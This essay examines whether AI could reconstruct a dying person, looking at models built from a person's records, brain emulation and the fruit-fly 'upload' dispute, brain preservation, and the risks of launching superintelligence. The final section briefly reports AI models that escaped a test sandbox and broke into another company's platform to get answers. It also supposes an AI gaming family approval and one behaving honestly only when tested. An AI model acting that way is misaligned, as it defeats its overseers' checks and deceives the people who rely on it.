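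The questions probably explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about matters further from anything the twins had seen. Better models and richer data also seem to help. When Park and colleagues checked whether their simulations were merely generic, those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations built from demographic facts alone were closer to the generic one.

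Later work in 2026 is less encouraging. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins could reproduce the average result of an experiment but gave little information about which people would depart from it. Newer models and fuller records improved some measures but did not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) is closer to Ruth's case, because it covers attempts to predict people's personality scores from text they had written. Most models' predictions stayed near what one would guess for anybody, and GPT-4, the best exception, did better only for some traits.

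All these tests used questions that thousands of people would answer the same way. Predicting that Ruth distrusts banks is much easier than knowing what her mother said to her on the morning of her wedding.

### The information gap

A rough calculation shows how much the records leave out. People speak about 16,000 words a day. If each word carries about 10 bits of information, then seventy years of speech comes to

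$$16{,}000 \times 365 \times 70 \times 10 \approx 4 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits},$$

or 4 gigabits. A brain with 100 trillion synapses, each with a strength that takes about 4 bits to record, holds

$$10^{14} \times 4 = 4 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits},$$

which is 100,000 times as much. Even this leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. And nobody has recorded everything Ruth ever said. If she wrote 500 words a day for thirty years, her archive holds about 55 megabits, and the gap is a factor of seven million.

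Because the gap is so large, many different brains could have written the same diary, so the diary model of Zanichelli and colleagues would have to invent any memory that wasn't recorded. Similarly, when Turchin asked his model to predict a new fact about him, its answers were plausible but generic.

Developers can limit how much a model of a person makes up. HereAfter AI, an app that lets relatives talk to a recorded "virtual you", restricts its answers to what the person supplied. *AI and the Afterlife* (Mladin, 2024) recounts that the app's founder, James Vlahos, told an interviewer that having the AI make things up could be "a horrible and deceptive experience for relatives". *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that makes skills from experts' published work and drops longer quotations that do not match the source. Such checks make a model more faithful to its sources, but a model that may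 only repeat Ruth's recorded stories is closer to an archive than to someone who could go on living.

Defenders of reconstruction reply that most of those 400 trillion bits don't matter. Some of the detail must be random, and much of the rest is common to all humans, or at least to everyone who grew up in the same place. Ruth's synapses store how to see edges, how to walk and what a kitchen is for, none of which distinguishes her from her neighbours. A language model already contains much of this shared knowledge in verbal form. One that Turchin used contained enough about Soviet and Russian life to identify his university professors, so he had less to explain. He estimates, partly from the length of famous memoirs, that the memories a person could usefully write down would fill about 10,000 pages, or 10 megabytes. Ruth's archive would be about three times that size.

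Some experimental evidence supports this. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A few facts about a person evidently predict survey answers almost as well as many do, but survey answers are the kind of thing a few facts ought to predict. The reply makes the gap much smaller without showing that the information still needed is in the diary. Ruth's timing when she tells a joke may be a tiny part of the information in her brain and still not appear anywhere in her emails.

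### Could a later AI fill the gaps?

Turchin and Sitelew expect a far more capable AI to complete the reconstruction. It would use the sideload as a framework and infer the person's mind from all the traces they left. Such an AI could certainly find more in the records than anyone can now. It might transcribe old recordings, connect a remark in one letter with a photograph taken years later, and search the records of everyone Ruth knew.

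The AI could not recover facts about a person that left no trace in the surviving records. If two different childhoods would have led to exactly the same diaries, letters and photographs, a more intelligent AI could better estimate which was more likely, but it could not determine which one happened. It would have to guess, and Ruth's family would find it harder to recognize a very good guess as a guess. New evidence would help more than a more intelligent AI, and a preserved brain is the obvious source. Turchin and Sitelew suggest that the two methods could work together, with the sideload used to check the memories of someone revived from cryonic storage.

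Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes starting well before death. An AI that spends years planning someone's week, drafting her messages and organising her notes would, on this view, stop being a model of her thinking and become part of it. Zhao sets three conditions. The person and the AI must adapt to each other, for at least six months. The AI must perform the mental function as she does, including in situations it has not met before. And changes to the AI must change what she in particular goes on to think or do. Zhao measures progress with the ratio

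$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi(c_i, A_t)}{\sum_i w_i\,\phi(c_i, H_0)},$$

where $\phi$ scores how fully the AI at time $t$ ($A_t$), or the person at the start ($H_0$), performs each mental function $c_i$. The weights $w_i$ reflect how often she uses that function and how much depends on it. An AI could therefore score well on her daily routines while lacking memories she seldom revisits.

One objection is that even a perfect weather model does not become part of the atmosphere. Zhao answers that a weather model sits outside the weather, while this AI sits inside the person's thinking and affects it. That is a fair answer while Ruth is alive, but it fails when she dies, which is when she needs it. Her death would break the loop, and Zhao accepts that the AI would then be a separate replica, whose claim to continue her would depend on $E$ at that moment. Zhao also concedes that most identity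 skills today are static descriptions that do not adapt to anyone, and that the traits that make people individuals may prove too complex to learn this way.

### What the builders claim about consciousness

Of these builders, only Rothblatt predicts a conscious result, and her prediction depends on software that does not yet exist. Turchin and Sitelew call sideloading the only immortality technology that worked as of 2024, yet they are almost certain that current sideloads feel nothing. They set aside the question of identity, and rank sideloading near the bottom of all methods for the chance that the result "will be me". Zhao claims only a transfer of mental functions and explicitly excludes consciousness. The argument assumes that every component a mental function needs shows in behaviour at some point, and Zhao admits that this is least plausible for felt experience and self-awareness.

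Asking the model whether it has feelings would not settle the question. Ruth's diaries are full of pain, pleasure and fear of death, so a good model of them would describe feelings whether or not it had any.

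## How close is science to copying a human brain?

Scan-and-copy would avoid the gaps in Ruth's diaries by working from her brain instead. It requires recording what neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and running a model built from both kinds of data. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed all three in five animals, and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The table gives the best results they found, updated with the fly and fish maps of 2026.

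| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Most wiring mapped | Best running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half | whole nervous system, in about ten animals | a virtual worm that crawls in a realistic zigzag |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | single circuits, such as the one that steadies the eyes |
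| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | tens of thousands | whole brain and nerve cord | a whole-brain model that predicts circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%) | detailed patches of cortex with inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | tiny areas, in patients | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%) | simplified networks of near-human size, run to test computers |

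### Recording a living brain

A neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, each last about a thousandth of a second. Electrodes can time each spike, but the best arrays reach only a few thousand neurons at once. To watch more of them, researchers usually give an animal's neurons a protein that glows when calcium flows into a firing cell, and film the brain through a microscope. They have recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way. But the films typically run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to separate successive spikes in many kinds of neuron. Newer proteins that respond to voltage can show single spikes, but so far only for short periods and in tens of thousands of neurons.

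Such recordings now yield about a hundred times as much data per second as they did in 2008. Even so, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, not even in the worm. In one study, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in each of some 60 worms for 16 minutes per worm.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording single neurons across a whole mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. fMRI covers the whole human brain but cannot pick out single neurons. Electrodes can, but doctors place them only in small areas and for medical reasons. The scan-and-copy pipeline starts with a recording of the person's neurons, which nobody could make for Ruth. Modellers would instead have to infer how her neurons behaved from how they looked after death.

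Nobody can yet make that inference reliably in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning to do it in small animals, where researchers can measure both activity and wiring, then applying the lessons to larger brains. Datasets that combine the two are starting to appear. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary one from Google, called Fish Fire&Wire, from the brain of a single zebrafish larva.

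### Mapping the wiring

The worm was the first animal with a complete connectome, which John White and his colleagues published in 1986 after 15 years' work. They had hoped to trace the neurons by computer, but their machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they traced them by hand on printed images with coloured pens. They had to combine images from five worms. An upload would need a map of one individual, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

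AI now does most of the tracing. First, a model repairs the seams in the images where technicians cut the tissue into blocks. Michał Januszewski of Google explains in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that this generative model makes the tissue look as if the gaps were not there. The repair is a guess, but it helps the tracing software follow each neuron from one block to the next. Google's flood-filling networks then start from a single point in the images and spread outwards until they have filled the neuron that contains it.

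In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published the largest connectome so far, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. The paper's preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports 166,691 neurons. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, technicians cut the tissue into 66 pieces. Seven electron microscopes then imaged the pieces over 13 months, repeatedly scanning the surface and shaving off a thin layer. People spent about 44 person-years correcting the software's tracing.

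Reports give different counts of the map's connections: more than 300 million in International Business Times, 125 million from Januszewski and Jain, and 124 million from Innovate UK. According to the preprint, software detected 312 million contacts between neurons, but only 40.1% of them, about 125 million, have a checked neuron at both ends, which explains the difference. In most of the others, the receiving side is a fragment that nobody has attached to its neuron. The software also missed about a fifth of the real contacts, and nearly a fifth of those it found were false.

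These errors matter little to a biologist who wants to know how one type of neuron usually connects to another, because they tend to average out over many similar cells. They would matter much more in a copy of one particular fly. If some of Ruth's memories each depend on a few contacts, a map of this quality could lose them.

Scientists have so far mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The best mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects are aiming for ten times that volume. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

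### What a human scan would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Even that figure is probably too low, because imaging costs depend on the volume of tissue, and a zebrafish larva's neurons are packed about 17 times as densely as a person's. If the whole cost rose with volume instead of with the number of neurons, a human brain would cost around 150 trillion dollars, more than the world economy produces in a year.

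A human brain has roughly 15 million times the volume of the tissue imaged in the fly project, so the same microscopes would need about 110 million machine-years to image it. Correcting the tracing at the same rate per neuron would take 23 million person-years. Newer microscopes scan faster, using many beams at once, and better software needs less correction. The price per neuron has fallen 165-fold in about forty years, but it would have to fall by that factor three more times, and then a little further, to bring Ruth's scan down to a million dollars.

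Storage is a smaller problem, but still a substantial one. Images of a human brain with a data point every 10 nanometres would take up 1.4 zettabytes at one byte per point, enough to fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. AI methods have compressed such images by a factor of up to 128.

Expansion microscopy might change these calculations. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, pulling the tissue's parts far enough apart to be seen with an ordinary light microscope. The method has resolved details of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex. It also lets researchers label particular proteins, including molecular "barcodes" that mark each neuron so that software can match up pieces of the same cell. Fast versions of the method have imaged whole mouse brains, but at a lower resolution, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal brain with the detailed versions.

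### Running a model

The simplest common rule for how a model's neurons behave is called leaky integrate-and-fire. It treats a neuron as having no shape and only one changing quantity, its voltage. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ rises with the input $I_i$ and leaks back towards a resting level:

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_i(t).$$

Here $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets.

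In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues applied this rule to the FlyWire connectome, a map of 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and took the strength of each connection almost directly from the map:

$$w_{ij} = k\, s_j\, n_{ij}.$$

The number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is $n_{ij}$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether neuron $j$ excites or inhibits others. The constant $k$ is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu's team found it by trial and error. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread along the pathways that make a real fly feed. This result is surprising for such a crude model, and it is the best evidence so far that we can learn a good deal about a brain's function from its wiring alone.

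Methods from AI help when a brain model has more parameters to fit. Software can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors, then adjust all the parameters together, as it does when engineers train an AI system. A team led by Janne Lappalainen trained a network wired like a fly's visual system to detect motion, and its predictions then matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments.

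Other models are built without a wiring map. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained AI networks that could predict each worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Andreas Tolias's group at Stanford has built what it calls a "digital twin" of part of the mouse's visual cortex by recording neurons while mice watched films, then training a network to predict how the same neurons would respond to new films. Such a twin can predict the activity of a mouse's neurons far better than any model yet built from a map alone. But it learns only what the neurons do during the recordings, and by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions it is a simulation. It would be no use to Ruth unless someone could first record most of her brain while she remembered most of her life.

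The main obstacle is knowing what to run, rather than having enough computing power. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, and a model of the worm would run on a laptop, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their report, that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations per second. Some 3,500 to 10,000 of the AI chips available in 2025 could hold a model that size, though moving data between them fast enough would be hard.

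### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks across a sandpit, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats slices of banana, while a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it. On 8 March the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the posts. He wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that the upload had "91% behavior accuracy" with only four ingredients: the graph of connections, strengths based on synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire rule.

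Two days later Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The engineers had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that another group had made from an X-ray scan. The two ran in a loop. When the virtual fly's leg touched sugar, or when dust settled on its antennae, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and the body moved for 15 milliseconds. The movement changed what the fly sensed, and the loop began again.

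A real fly has more than a thousand command neurons, but the engineers used only a handful: two for steering, one for forward speed, and a few others for grooming and feeding. They set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The brain model could signal the fly to go forward or turn, but the leg movements came from controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies. A separate model, Lappalainen's, processed what the fly saw, but Eon Systems described its effect on behaviour as "decorative". Andregg acknowledged in his announcement that the fly could not learn. Neither he nor the technical account explained what the 91% measured.

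Kenneth Hayworth, who helped to make the male fly connectome and hopes that brain preservation will lead to uploading, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He argued that in a real upload, all 100,000-odd neurons would behave as they do in a living fly doing the same things. To build one, neuroscientists still need to measure the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse. He accused Eon of trying to attract investors by claiming a victory that belonged to future researchers.

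Others asked how much of the behaviour in the video came from the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon's model had none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body already trained to balance and walk can turn even badly timed signals into steps, and so hide the brain model's mistakes. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants to see a model's internal activity compared with a living fly's, for example in the ring of neurons that serves as the fly's compass.

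Within two weeks, another group had tested this objection in an experiment. *The digital sphinx* describes a virtual fly body controlled by a model of a worm's nervous system. The group put a trainable network between the two and rewarded it when the legs moved like a walking fly's. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the worm's brain could control the fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a fly that walks and flies realistically with a trained network and no connectome. The sphinx does not reproduce Eon's method, however, because Eon's engineers chose their connections by hand and did not train them.

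Andregg told The Verge that uploading has levels, and there is some support for this. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types, neurons modelled at least as points, and time steps short enough to capture spikes. Shiu's model meets most of these requirements, though it gives every cell type the same electrical properties. The report's web summary discloses that Shiu co-wrote the report, works at Eon and owns shares in the company. But an upload is supposed to be a particular individual, and nobody knows what this fly had learned, so nobody could check whether the model preserves it. Eon itself wrote that the work did not prove that structure alone was enough to recover everything a fly does.

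The company does not seem to have published further results since March. Since then, two new maps have included the nerve cord, which its model lacked. Teams at Harvard and Princeton published the first, a fly connectome, in June 2026 (Business News This Week, *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*). They found that circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours locally, without a central hub in the brain, which suggests that Eon's model was missing more than the muscles' wiring. After the second, a male connectome, came out in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible AI model trained on top of the connectome produced the behaviour.

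### What a wiring map leaves out

According to Mineault, a modeller who has counted the synapses must still guess the exact strength of each one, the delay before it acts and the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. The map of synapses also shows little of the brain's chemistry. Neurons release neuromodulators, substances that drift beyond a single synapse and change how whole circuits respond, as happens in hunger or fear. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of neuromodulators. Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that one would not have predicted from the connectome, because some of them travelled outside the synapses.

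Most models also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which help regulate synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can show which of these things an emulation would need.

For Ruth, the most serious omissions concern learning. A fly's brain is largely the same from one fly to the next, and its wiring accounts for much of what it does. Learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. Shiu's model could reproduce feeding behaviour from synapse counts alone because evolution had built that behaviour into the fly's wiring. Ruth's memory of her wedding, however, is specific to her brain. If she stored it by strengthening existing synapses, a model based only on synapse counts would miss it.

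Electron microscope images do contain some clues to how strong a synapse is. Researchers who remapped the worm in 2019 estimated each synapse's strength from the number of slices it spanned, and protein labels from expansion microscopy might improve on those estimates. The rules by which synapses change are harder to get because the images show a single moment. Without those rules, an upload might keep its old memories but be unable to form new ones. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study, led by Columbia University, that combined a partial connectome of the elephantnose fish with other data to explain how one circuit learns to predict what the fish will sense. The study covers only one circuit in one fish, but it shows that modellers can work out a learning rule when they have both wiring and physiological data.

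### When might a human emulation be possible?

Recent forecasts differ widely, and the most optimistic come from people selling something or raising money for it. In March 2026 Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Hayworth wrote the same month that a true upload of a fly was probably years to decades away, that a mouse connectome alone would take a decade or more, and that a human upload would take many decades and perhaps centuries. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, is more hopeful. It forecasts emulations of small animals within the next several years and a human one that might come within the lifetime of people now alive. In September Januszewski and Jain called modelling the human brain "out of reach" and gave no date.

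These forecasts barely cover what would happen if AI began to do most of the research. It could help a great deal, because the field has fewer than 500 people and AI systems could work on it in numbers that no university could hire. They could write better tracing software, fit models, design microscopes and look for the rules that connect a neuron's structure to its behaviour. AI has already cut the cost of correcting the tracing, once the largest expense in connectomics, to about the cost of taking the images.

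If correction and imaging now cost about the same, even free and perfect correction would only halve the bill, and Ruth's scan would still cost more than 4 trillion dollars. The remaining money would pay for imaging machines, which have to pass over every part of the tissue. Measuring the missing physiology will also take time. Berg and colleagues sorted the male fly's neurons into 11,691 types, and a person or robot will have to put electrodes into living cells to learn how neurons of many of those types respond to their inputs. An AI could choose the most informative experiments and run thousands side by side, but it would still need data from neurons to find out how they behave.

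The forecasts of many decades assume that human researchers will keep working at roughly their present pace, so they could turn out to be much too long. Faster progress would require cheaper ways of imaging tissue as well as better software. Whether copying a human brain takes twenty years or two hundred, Ruth has one year to live, so scan-and-copy can help her only if her brain is preserved after she dies.

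## Could preserved brains wait for a later AI to upload them?

With preservation, people alive today would only have to stop Ruth's brain from decaying, and a later AI would upload it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a general form of this reasoning as an objection to its own case for preparing early. The objection is that if people build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and it is aligned (has the goals its developers intended), it can solve most other problems for them. But no AI could measure structure that had decayed, so preservation has to start within minutes of Ruth's death.

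### Fixing a brain in place

In ordinary cryonics, as Formosa Deportiva describes it, technicians replace the blood with cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze, and cool the body to −196°C with liquid nitrogen. The water in the tissue hardens into a kind of glass instead of forming ice crystals. However, cryoprotectants also draw water out of the brain. In 2026 the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and his colleagues examined rabbit brains preserved this way. In an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, they reported no visible ice damage but enough shrinkage to obscure the anatomy.

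Fahy and Aurelia Song, then a colleague, had published an alternative in 2015, called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Before adding the cryoprotectant, they pump in glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, which bonds neighbouring proteins together and holds the cells' structure in place. No existing technology can undo those bonds selectively, so the tissue will never work again unless someone invents machines that repair it molecule by molecule. An upload needs only the information in the tissue, but ordinary cryonics leaves more hope of a biological revival. Future Timeline (2026) notes that another team restored electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue in 2025.

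Preserving a brain's structure can save only the memories that survive when its activity stops, and long-term memories seem to. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory probably depends on activity, so Ruth might lose the memory of her last moments.

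The main evidence for fixation comes from electron microscopy. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which Kenneth Hayworth co-founded, offered prizes for preserving a whole brain well enough that people could trace its fibres in the images from each synapse back to its cell. Judges checked regions that looked poorly preserved as well as samples from elsewhere. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Song and Fahy's method won with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. But these were laboratory animals in ideal conditions, and by 2025 nobody had shown the same quality across a whole human brain with any method.

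With people, the difficulty is delay. Within minutes of blood flow stopping, the brain's smallest vessels swell and clog, and fixative can't reach the tissue they supply. Nectome, the company Song co-founded, preserved its first human brain in 2018, starting two and a half hours after the woman's death, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*. After years of work on pigs, Song (2026) says in *Less Dead* that the procedure must start within 12 minutes of death. *Ex vivo, in situ perfusion protocol for human brain fixation* reports that human tissue is good enough for electron microscopy if fixation starts within four hours. The two limits can both be right, because an upload would need every region of the brain, and one sample can look excellent while a region that the fixative never reached has decayed.

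Fahy's study also included samples from one man's brain, preserved without fixative. *Honey, I Shrunk the Brain* points out that he had spent two days dying with too little oxygen and that his brain then went three hours without blood flow. Even so, the cells and synapses looked shrunken but mostly intact. This result is encouraging for people who die in ordinary ways, but it comes from a single brain, and the samples were only from the cortex.

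### What Ruth could buy in 2026

Nectome began advance sales in March 2026. A client would travel to a house in Oregon with her family and take lethal drugs under the state's assisted-dying law. Once a nurse had declared her dead, a team would connect tubes to the arteries at her heart, wash out the blood and pump in the fixative. Her body would then keep for months at room temperature, long enough for an open-casket funeral, before being stored at −32°C, which an industrial freezer can maintain without liquid nitrogen.

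Nectome charges $250,000 for a preservation, though Harms reported in *Nectome* that early offers started at $20,000 until the end of April. Harms, an AI alignment researcher, visited the company in March, when it had not yet preserved a client. He noted that its pigs were young and healthy and, as he understood it, had not died from swallowed drugs, which can take hours to kill a person. He estimated a 75% chance that Nectome would lose significant parts of many early clients. He still thought it was probably the best option available and bought two preservations. Nectome later hired him to write about its work.

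The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 for ordinary cryonics. Harms believes that most cryonics clients are preserved more than a day after death, so with this cheaper service the brain would often be badly damaged before preservation began.

Oregon allows assisted dying only for people whom doctors expect to die within six months. Ruth has perhaps a year, so she does not qualify yet. Once she qualified, she would have to weigh living out her remaining months against the risk that a stroke, a sudden death or the spread of her cancer would ruin her brain before it could be preserved.

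### What neuroscientists, doctors and practitioners expect

Three surveys have asked people with relevant knowledge whether preservation could work. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) emailed specialists in memory traces and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, from 12% of the specialists and 7% of the presenters, and 230 people finished the survey. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), by the same three researchers, surveyed 334 US physicians through an online platform. McKenzie and Cerullo's group invited 46 people who work in preservation, and 22 responded.

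| Who answered | What they judged | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | A well-preserved animal brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% (median) |
| Neuroscientists | An emulation built from such a brain could reproduce the animal's memory behaviour | 40% (median) |
| Neuroscientists | The same, with recordings from that animal's living neurons as well | 62% (median) |
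| Physicians | A patient's brain, intact down to its synapses, would keep much of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible | 25.5% (median) |
| Preservation practitioners | Emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 | 62% (mean) |

The neuroscientists' answers clustered around 10% and 75% rather than around 41%. Specialists in memory traces gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group, though that difference could be due to chance. Of the physicians, 47% found revival implausible and 28% found it plausible.

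None of the neuroscientists' or physicians' figures is Ruth's chance of waking up, because the questions assumed that the preservation had gone well. The physicians read that scans and biopsies had shown the patient's brain to be intact. The practitioners considered what might go wrong in a real case. On average they saw a 38% chance that current methods would fail even when performed perfectly, a 36% chance of dying too far from a provider, and a 35% chance of a botched procedure. (These risks overlap, so nobody should multiply them.)

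The surveys also came from people with a stake in the answer. Kendziorra runs a preservation company, Tomorrow Biostasis, and McKenzie works for a non-profit provider. The answers are opinions about something nobody has seen. According to an undated statement in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8*, nobody has yet validated the claim that preserved brains contain usable memories.

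### Should a dying person want AI sooner or safer?

Supporters of preservation think AI strengthens the case for buying it now. The median neuroscientist expected the first human emulation around 2125, and something could go wrong with Ruth's storage in any year before then. If AI did the research in twenty years, her brain would have to last only that long. Someone who died unpreserved shortly before such an AI arrived would also narrowly miss being rescued. The arguments against buying are the price, the months of life she might give up, and the danger from the AI itself. The practitioners put the chance of human extinction during the storage period at 32% on average, and extinction would leave no one to revive preserved people.

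A person who expects AI to cure death also has a reason to want it quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

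$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while developers make the AI safer, and in many of them the best course is to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He does not present this result as his overall view. When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that such a calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that its narrow standpoint was correct.

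If brains are preserved, a death during the wait might not be final. Bostrom shows, without relying on uploading, that lower death rates justify longer waits. He suggests that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, they could spend 50 years making AI safe with the same risk of death they now face in less than ten years.

His simplest calculation can be extended to preservation. Suppose developers can launch now, with risk $x$, or wait until the risk is gone. A person has a chance $s$ of living through the wait and, if she dies, a chance $p$ that preservation eventually brings her back. Leaving aside the few years of ordinary life in between, launching now is better for her only if

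$$1 - x > s + (1-s)p, \quad \text{or} \quad x < (1-s)(1-p).$$

At Bostrom's average death rate, someone has a 22% chance of dying during a ten-year wait. Without preservation, she would do better with an immediate launch if its risk of killing her were below 22%. If preservation worked a quarter of the time, roughly the physicians' figure, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 17%. If it worked nine times in ten, that limit would fall to 2%. Ruth would almost certainly die during the wait, so a one-in-four chance of successful preservation would lower her limit from nearly 100% to 75%. She would have more reason to wait, but would still gain from a launch that was too risky for most people.

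Brain preservation currently does almost nothing to ease the pressure to hurry worldwide. About 170,000 people die every day, and Harms estimates that providers preserve fewer than 50 a year. Preservation could ease that pressure only if far more people could get it and had good reason to think it worked.

### Who could check the AI's work?

Ruth needs the AI to leave humanity alive and also to reconstruct her, rather than somebody like her. Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI. They train it by scoring what it does, and it may learn to score well in ways they never wanted. When OpenAI tested two of its models on finding and exploiting software flaws in July 2026, the models escaped their sealed test environment and broke into another company's platform to get the answers. An AI trained to produce uploads whom families recognise might likewise learn to convince the families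 without reconstructing the person they knew.

Even an AI with exactly the right goals would have to guess in places. If clots had kept the fixative out of part of Ruth's cortex, the AI would have to fill in the missing tissue, much as Google's software fills the seams in maps of the fly brain. Small repairs of that kind may do no harm. But if the AI had to fill in a whole region, it would be inventing part of a person, and Ruth would be unable to object.

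Nectome asks its clients which methods of revival they would accept. One option it suggests is to permit uploading only after 1,000 people have tried it and liked it. That would protect Ruth from an obviously bad procedure, but not from one that invented a plausible person in her place, because a thousand invented people could also say they were happy with the result. The virtual fly from Eon Systems, which Song also helped to found, has already shown that lifelike behaviour can come from something other than the copied brain.

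Animals allow a stricter test because experimenters can control what the animals learn. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. One of the paper's authors ran that study, and no other group has repeated it. The worms have about 300 neurons and were tested alive, so the study shows that a memory can survive freezing, but not that anyone can read one from a fixed brain.

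A direct test would be to train twenty mice to turn left or right in a maze, with a coin toss setting the direction for each, then preserve their brains and ask the AI which way each mouse had learned to turn. General knowledge of mice would not help, and guessing would get all twenty right only about once in a million attempts. One practitioner in McKenzie and Cerullo's survey wanted this sort of evidence, linking preserved wiring to preserved memories in mammals, before trusting any measure of quality. Even a perfect score would leave doubts about Ruth. The memory of a left turn is much simpler than the memory of a wedding, and a laboratory can preserve a mouse under anaesthetic without the delay that follows a human death. A misaligned AI might also work honestly on the mice but not on Ruth.

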